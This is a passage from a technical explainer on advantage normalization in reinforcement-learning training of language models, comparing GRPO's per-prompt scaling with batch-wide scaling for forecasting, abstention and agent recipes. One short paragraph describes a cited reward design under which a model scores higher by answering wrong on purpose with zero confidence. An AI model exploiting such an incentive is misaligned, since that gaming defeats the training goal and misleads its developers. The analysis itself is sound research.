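In forecasting, per-prompt scaling can train the model toward the wrong probability, because the reward for a stated probability depends on an outcome that is partly chance. When each answer to a prompt has a fixed reward, as in mathematics, per-prompt scaling changes how much the prompt counts in training but not which answer is best.

### Rewards for honest forecasts

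Let $q$ now be the true probability of an event and $h$ the probability the model states. Each real event has only one outcome, so we define $q$ as the share that happen among events the model cannot tell apart. A scoring rule turns $h$ and the outcome into a reward, and it is proper if stating $h = q$ gives the highest expected reward.

The Brier score, used as a reward, is $-(1-h)^2$ if the event happens and $-h^2$ if it does not. The expected reward changes with $h$ at the rate

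$$2\,[\,q(1-h) - (1-q)h\,] = 2(q-h),$$

which is positive below $q$, negative above it and zero at $h = q$. The logarithmic score is $\log h$ if the event happens and $\log(1-h)$ if it does not. Its slope, $(q-h)/(h(1-h))$, is also zero only at $h = q$.

The logarithmic score has no lower limit, which can cause problems in training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports steadier training with the Brier score and suggests its bounded range as a possible reason. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with the logarithmic score when a model both answers a question and states its confidence. The paper adds a scoring rule to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With the logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly states 50% confidence gets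 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. With the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.25, which is better than the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

### How per-prompt scaling moves the target

Suppose all the forecasts $h_i$ in a group lie close to $h$, with mean $\bar h$ and standard deviation $s$. The event has a single outcome, which determines the rewards of the whole group. Over such a narrow range the Brier score is almost a straight line. If the event happens, the centered rewards are about $2(1-h)(h_i - \bar h)$, and if it does not, they are about $-2h(h_i - \bar h)$. Averaged over the two outcomes, the mean-only advantage is

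$$2\,[\,q(1-h) - (1-q)h\,]\,(h_i - \bar h) = 2(q-h)(h_i - \bar h).$$

This favors higher forecasts when $h$ is below $q$ and lower forecasts when $h$ is above $q$, so training converges to the true probability.

The group standard deviation is $2(1-h)s$ if the event happens and $2hs$ if it does not. Dividing by it removes the factors $1-h$ and $h$, and the average advantage becomes

$$[\,q - (1-q)\,]\,\frac{h_i - \bar h}{s} = (2q-1)\,\frac{h_i - \bar h}{s}.$$

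The expression no longer depends on the current forecast $h$. When $q$ is above one half, higher forecasts gain on average, however high the forecasts already are, so training pushes $h$ toward 1, and when $q$ is below one half, it pushes $h$ toward 0. The logarithmic score leads to the same expression because the magnitudes of its slopes, $1/h$ and $-1/(1-h)$, also cancel.

If an event has a true probability of 0.8 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.79 and 0.81, the model is already right on average, so training should not change it. The table shows the advantage of the higher forecast.

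| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only advantage | +0.004 | −0.016 | 0 |
| GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Overconfidence lowers the reward four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it raises it when the event does, but it raises the reward four times as often as it lowers it, so the two effects cancel. GRPO makes the gain and the loss equally large, so only their frequency matters.

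Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. They prove that in large groups the scaled update points toward a distorted set of probabilities, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards the group would get under that outcome. For a yes-or-no event with all forecasts close to $h$, the distorted target $\tilde q$ satisfies

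$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

At $q = h = 0.8$, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the target has moved to 98%.

The distortion depends on where the forecasts lie. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both outcomes produce the same standard deviation and the target is correct. Bereket and Leskovec simulated this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) for an event with a 70% probability. GRPO's advantages were accurate for evenly spread forecasts, but increasingly favored overconfident ones as the forecasts clustered around 70%. The error grew as the forecasts became more extreme. With more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

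### One divisor for the whole batch

A batch-wide divisor should avoid this problem. In a large batch, one event's outcome barely affects the standard deviation, so the divisor is nearly the same whether or not the event happens. The average push stays proportional to $q - h$, and training still settles at $h = q$.

The batch does not have to be very large. Suppose it contains 64 independent events, each with a true probability of 0.8 and an equally narrow group of forecasts. Batches with many surprises have a larger standard deviation, so they count slightly less, and this pushes the forecasts up a little. By a second-order approximation, the forecasts would settle at about 0.805.

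That holds for REINFORCE++ with group baseline. Plain REINFORCE++ has nearly the same resting point, but its baseline is very noisy in this task. With forecasts of 0.79 and 0.81, the rewards are near −0.04 when the event happens and near −0.64 when it does not. The difference between the forecasts accounts for only about 0.1% of the reward variance over such a batch, and the rest comes from the outcomes, which the model cannot influence.

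All of this is inference from the formulas, since none of the forecasting experiments below tests REINFORCE++ or its variant. Liu and colleagues compared the two divisors with the same group mean, but they used mathematics problems and measured only accuracy.

### Calibration with and without scaling

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect in a setting where they knew the true probabilities. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories and drew each category's rate of "yes" answers at random between 0 and 1. A minimal model, with a separate set of parameters for each category, chose one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. The reward was the logarithmic score.

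Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was then trained on results from an experiment that reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model had to state the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The test used genes that were not in the training data.

Both experiments compared GRPO, GRPO without the divisor, RLOO and PPO. Expected calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Forecasts are sorted into ten bins, and the error is the average across bins of the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

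| Method | Synthetic: calibration error | Synthetic: accuracy | Genes: calibration error | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the divisor | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

In the synthetic test, GRPO ended at 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and at 0.01 for every category below it, as the derivation predicts. The size of the error also fits the derivation. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average distance from the nearer of 0.01 and 0.99, the most extreme probabilities the model could state, is 0.24.

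A benchmark that measures only accuracy cannot detect overconfidence. If an event has a probability of 0.8, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.99 both favor the likelier outcome, so both are right 80% of the time. However, the forecast of 0.99 has a higher expected Brier loss (0.20 instead of 0.16) and a higher expected logarithmic loss (0.93 instead of 0.50).

Clipping did not cause GRPO's calibration error. In the synthetic test, the error was 0.239 with either one or ten updates per batch, even when Bereket and Leskovec set a very tight clipping limit.

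The gene experiment is harder to interpret. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which was at step 180 each time. GRPO's validation reward began to fall early in training, but they used its step 180 checkpoint too, to see where it would end up. Stopping GRPO earlier might have given a smaller error. PPO's good calibration is also only weak evidence about batch-wide scaling, because the paper's formula has no divisor, although many PPO implementations scale advantages over the batch.

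### Forecasting real events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model saw each question once, together with news from before the forecast date, and was rewarded according to its Brier score. With GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

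Extreme forecasts can be right, since some events are nearly certain. The average Brier loss on 3,300 later questions was 0.210 with the divisor and 0.206 without it, and the confidence intervals overlap. Removing the divisor made some answers switch between English and Chinese or break into fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text before training on more data.

Ye and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test. Their model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and searches a news archive before assigning a probability to each possible outcome of an event. They trained it with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without per-prompt scaling, and kept everything else the same. Each group had 16 forecasts. The table gives the results after 39 training steps, on 3,188 forecasts about 230 new events. Lower Brier losses and logarithmic scores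 closer to zero are better.

| Training reward | Per-prompt scaling | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Scaling worsened both scores under both rewards, and the effect grew during training. The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Training with the logarithmic reward and per-prompt scaling raised the model's loss above that of uniform guessing.

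The 121 invalid forecasts account for roughly half of the gap between 0.763 and 0.673 in the Brier pair, because each counts as a loss of 2, the worst possible. They make almost no difference in the logarithmic pair. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, scaling still did significantly worse on both scores.

The share of forecasts whose most probable outcome came true did not differ significantly in either pair (p = 0.099 and p = 0.114). Ye and colleagues split the Brier loss into reliability, which measures how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Most of the worsening was in reliability. The scaled models were too confident but ranked outcomes about as well as the unscaled ones.

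The significance tests account for variation between test events but not between training runs, and each version appears to have been trained only once. The proof also assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, but this model may find different articles each time it searches. Still, the results from the two pairs agree with each other and with the simpler experiments, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

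Other forecasting projects also leave out the divisor, though not always because of calibration. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) omit it in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* because they expect training to be more stable without it when the rewards in a group differ little.

### When the size of the penalty is an instruction

Per-prompt scaling causes a related problem when a model has to decide whether to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the user state a required accuracy $t$ in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If an answer is correct with probability $q$, the average reward for answering is $(q-t)/(1-t)$, so the model should answer only when $q$ is above $t$.

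The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at a target of 90%. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and the model declines to answer in the other four. The mean-only advantage of a wrong answer is −0.5 at the lower target and −4.5 at the higher one, but the GRPO advantage is −1 at both. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the average GRPO advantage of answering is again proportional to $2q-1$, so the model learns to answer whenever $q$ is above 50%, whatever target the user set. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals preserve some information about the size of the penalty, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

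In their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, per-prompt scaling led the model to decline almost the same share of questions at targets of 10%, 50% and 90%. Their full method, which leaves out the divisor, raised that share from about 19% at a target of 10% to 49% at a target of 90%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. When the model had to answer every question, removing the divisor had no consistent effect on accuracy.

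Leaving out the divisor was not enough, because very large penalties made training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all rewards for a prompt by $(1-t)^b$, which shrinks them at high targets without changing when the model should answer. With $b$ fixed at 1, the model again failed to distinguish the targets, but raising $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 worked. A batch-wide divisor would also preserve the relative sizes of the penalties within a batch, but He and colleagues did not test one. A few prompts with targets near 100% could dominate the batch's standard deviation.

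## What published training recipes and software use

Every 2025 and 2026 recipe below that specifies its centering subtracts the group mean rather than the batch mean used in the original REINFORCE++. The recipes differ in what they divide by, and few of their developers test that choice.

DeepSeek has dropped the standard-deviation divisor from its own method, GRPO. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides by the group standard deviation, but the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the group mean. DeepSeek gives no reason for the change and still calls the method GRPO. The newer formula still divides by answer length, so it includes only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes.

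The Allen Institute for AI also leaves out the divisor in *Olmo 3* (2025), citing the difficulty bias. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team first removed every prompt that the starting model solved in more than five of eight attempts, so early in training there were few very easy prompts that a divisor could overweight. The team writes that it could not test all the algorithmic choices because experiments were too expensive.

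Two teams that train agents stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation because of near-ties. Cursor, in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) on a coding model, objects that dividing greatly magnifies small differences in behavior when all attempts in a group are equally correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, trained models to operate desktop and web applications, with 16 attempts per task and partial credit between 0 and 1. They dropped the division because it amplifies noise in nearly uniform groups. If 15 attempts score 1 and one scores 0.95, GRPO gives the weakest attempt an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had scored 0. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives −0.047.

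The main text of *CUA-GYM* includes the standard deviation in the formula, and only an appendix states that the training runs did not use it.

NVIDIA's teams have made opposite choices. *BroRL* (2025) uses the recipe of ProRLv2, a project on prolonged training, which normalizes advantages as REINFORCE++ with group baseline does. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keep per-prompt scaling, even in chat training with a reward model, where near-ties in reward should make it most harmful. Both recipes make a single update per batch and have no KL penalty, so the scaling can't change the balance between penalty and reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls its algorithm asynchronous GRPO, meaning that the model generates new answers while training continues, but gives no formula for the advantage.

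*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), on agents that plan tasks on mobile phones, keeps per-prompt scaling but sets a minimum for the divisor. The minimum applies once the model solves a task reliably and the reward mainly separates efficient from inefficient solutions. It equals $\sqrt{p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})}$, where $p_{\text{high}}$ is the success rate at which this phase begins. If $p_{\text{high}}$ were 90%, the divisor could not fall below 0.3, so a group of successful attempts whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.03 would get advantages a tenth as large as under GRPO.

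The table also includes *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, and several recipes from earlier sections. The last column lists any divisor comparisons that accompany a recipe.

| Recipe | Centering | Scaling | Stated reason | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | group mean | none | none | none |
| *Olmo 3* | group mean | none | difficulty bias | none |
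| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | within the group | none | small differences in equally correct groups | none |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | group mean | none | noise in nearly uniform groups | none |
| *Aryabhata 2* | group mean | none | none | none |
| Weng and colleagues | group mean | fixed factor of 6 | near-ties in graded rewards | one diagnostic test, in favor |
| *Magistral* | group mean | minibatch | earlier practice | no significant difference |
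| ScaleRL | group mean | batch | theory, marginally better result | similar performance |
| *BroRL* | group mean | batch | taken over from ProRLv2 | none |
| *SeeUPO* | group mean | batch | convergence guarantee | batch and group nearly equal, none worse |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | group mean | per prompt | none | none |
| *Qwen-Planner-Agent* | group mean | per prompt, with a minimum | small efficiency differences | none |
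| *Nemotron 3 Super* | not given | not given | none | none |

Adoption shows that a choice can work at scale, but not that it caused the result. The two *CUA-GYM* models improved from 54.5% to 62.1% and from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. But they also got thousands of new training tasks and a round of imitation learning, and Wang, Lu and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once. It is not known what the same models would have scored with a divisor.

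The adopters also did not all choose their rules independently. *Olmo 3* takes its rule from the Dr. GRPO paper, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* follows its predecessor, and Jian Hu is the first author of both ProRLv2 and *REINFORCE++*.

### One name, several computations

The name of a training recipe is often not enough to identify its advantage formula. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both use GRPO, but only DeepSeek-V3 divides by the group standard deviation. The name "REINFORCE++" is even less specific about the formula.

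According to its documentation, Swift can scale advantages by group, by batch or not at all, using the `scale_rewards` setting, which defaults to group. With batch scaling, the default `grpo` estimator divides by the standard deviation of the original rewards, while `reinforce_plus_plus` first subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the results. For the earlier batch, with seven, four and one correct answers out of eight, these divisors are 0.5 and 0.395, so every advantage is 27% larger under `reinforce_plus_plus`.

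The gap widens when prompts differ more in difficulty. If each prompt gets eight answers, and the model solves half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the divisors are about 0.5 and 0.2. Within one batch, the two versions update the model in the same direction, but the second takes a step 2.5 times as long. A KL penalty in the loss also has correspondingly less weight relative to the reward term in the second version.

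Both versions subtract the group mean, so Swift's `reinforce_plus_plus` is the variant with group baseline and needs several answers per prompt.

The documentation for RLinf, another training library, covers both methods. Its example for plain REINFORCE++ uses one answer per prompt and a batch size of 8,192. The example for the variant uses 16 answers per prompt and a batch size of 512, which also gives 8,192 answers if the batch size counts prompts. The documentation describes REINFORCE++ as avoiding PPO's clipping, although Hu and colleagues keep it. The plain example sets two KL coefficients, 0.001 for the penalty in the reward and 0.0001 for a separate penalty in the loss. The page is inconsistent about the KL estimator, listing half the squared log-ratio as the default but later naming the log-ratio itself.

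The name of the software also gives little indication of how advantages were normalized. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) used the GRPO trainer in the TRL library and divided by the group standard deviation. Wang, Lu and colleagues built on the verl library and set the option `divide_by_std` to false.

*GDPO* divides by both a group and a batch standard deviation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) incorrectly lists *Magistral* and REINFORCE++ as doing the same.

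### Details that change the advantages

Training software can compute the mean and standard deviation for normalization over the whole batch or separately within each minibatch used for an update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that small minibatches give noisy statistics. For example, if 5% of answers are correct and plain REINFORCE++ normalizes within minibatches of 32 answers to different prompts, about 19% of minibatches will contain no correct answer and give no learning signal. A correct answer would get an advantage of +5.6 if it were the only correct one in its minibatch and +2.6 if it were one of four, compared with about +4.4 when normalizing over a large batch.

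*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020), a study of simulated robots, found that normalization within minibatches was harmful. A second normalization scheme helped the smaller of two networks but did not remove the instability later in training, so noisy statistics were probably not its only cause.

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) and *Residual Advantage* (2026) compute the batch mean and standard deviation over tokens rather than answers, as does the main equation in the REINFORCE++ paper. If half the answers are correct and rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, counting each answer once gives a mean reward of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. If the correct answers have 500 tokens each and the wrong ones 1,500, counting tokens lowers the mean to 0.25 and gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

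In the variant with group baseline, counting tokens means that the centered rewards no longer average zero over the batch. Suppose half the groups have this mixture of short correct and long wrong answers, and the other half are silent groups with 1,000 tokens per answer. The token average of the centered rewards is then −0.125. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation gives every answer in the silent groups an advantage of +0.38, even if all of them are wrong. The offset works like a baseline, so it mainly adds noise, but it defeats the purpose of subtracting the group mean. Counting each answer once or removing silent groups beforehand avoids the problem.

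In agent training, long attempts can get more weight in the normalization statistics even when those statistics aren't computed over tokens. Wang, Lu and colleagues split each attempt into overlapping training samples, one for every ten turns, and give each sample the attempt's full reward, so an attempt with 100 turns produces about five times as many samples as one with 20. They compute the group mean over the 16 attempts, so long attempts get no extra weight in the centering. Long attempts would get extra weight if a program computed batch statistics over the samples.

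If the three-prompt batch also contained three prompts with eight correct answers each, whose advantages are all zero, the standard deviation of the centered rewards would fall from 0.395 to 0.280, and the advantages in the mixed groups would grow by 41%. They would grow by only 15% if the centered rewards were divided by the standard deviation of the original rewards instead.

If a share $m$ of the groups is mixed, including the silent groups in the centered deviation multiplies the mixed groups' advantages by $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the loss also averages over all answers, the zeros from silent groups multiply the update by $m$, so the net factor is $\sqrt{m}$. Removing silent groups before both calculations makes the factor 1. Recipes that filter out silent groups, as *BroRL* does, therefore need to specify when they do so.

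*Nemotron 3 Super* trains on 21 kinds of tasks at once, and *Olmo 3* combines right-or-wrong mathematics rewards with a judge's scores between 0 and 1 for chat. If a batch has equally many mathematics and chat groups, and the chat rewards' standard deviation is a tenth as large as that of the mathematics rewards, chat contributes about 1% of the total squared advantage under a shared divisor and half under per-prompt scaling. This may be a reason to keep per-prompt scaling in mixed training, though a separate divisor for each task would also balance the tasks, without giving extra weight to groups with nearly tied rewards.

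Tasks that follow one another create a related problem, since the batch deviation can jump when the task changes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts the group mean and divides by a running average of the batch deviation,

$$\hat\sigma \leftarrow \beta\,\hat\sigma + (1-\beta)\,\sigma_{\text{batch}},$$

where β is now the share of the old average that each step keeps. This gave a smoother advantage scale and steadier learning across tasks. But the divisor lags behind. With β = 0.99, for example, half of the old task's influence remains after 69 steps.

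In plain REINFORCE++, the choice between rewards of 0 and 1 and rewards of −1 and 1 matters only if the reward includes another term, such as a KL penalty. With RLinf's coefficient of 0.001 and a log-ratio that averages 0.1 per token over 1,000 tokens, the penalty on the first token adds up to 0.1. That is a tenth of the gap between right and wrong answers when rewards are 0 and 1, and a twentieth when they are −1 and 1.

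The choice of reward values can change which answer scores higher. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies an accuracy reward by a format reward. If both are 0 or 1, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its format. If accuracy were −1 or 1 instead, a wrong answer would get −1 in the right format and 0 in the wrong one, so training would favor breaking the format when the answer was likely to be wrong. Centering the rewards or dividing them by a positive number would not reverse that order.

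### What to log during training

A shrinking batch standard deviation is the simplest warning sign, because batch-wide scaling divides by it and so enlarges the advantages. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) shows this happening in PPO. As the model came close to fitting its training set, normalization turned small remaining advantages into a large and growing range. Without normalization, the training reward was comparable and the AIME 2025 scores were better. This is evidence against batch-wide scaling late in training, although errors in PPO's value network may make the problem worse there than in REINFORCE++. Logging the standard deviations of both the original and the centered rewards also shows how much the two versions in Swift differ.

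A log of the silent-group share should count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, since all-correct groups need harder prompts and all-wrong groups need easier prompts or more attempts. The groups have to be counted before any filtering. *Olmo 3* keeps sampling until it has enough mixed groups to fill a batch of constant size, so a log of the final batches would not show how many groups it discarded.

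The effect of a divisor is most directly visible in how update size varies with a prompt's success rate. The table gives expected update sizes for eight answers per prompt, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate. The calculation uses the identity from Bay and Yearick, counts silent groups (all answers correct or all wrong) as zero, and assumes that the contrast between correct and wrong answers has the same magnitude for every prompt.

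| Success rate | Batch-wide or no scaling | Per-prompt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Average absolute advantages are easy to log, but they don't capture differences in the contrast. Measuring the gradient for each range of success rates takes extra computation, so doing it every few hundred steps is a reasonable compromise. The ranges should use success rates from earlier attempts, not from the group being measured. A mixed group of eight answers has a success rate of at least 12.5%, so using the group's own rate would make the hardest prompts appear either as silent groups or as easier than they are.
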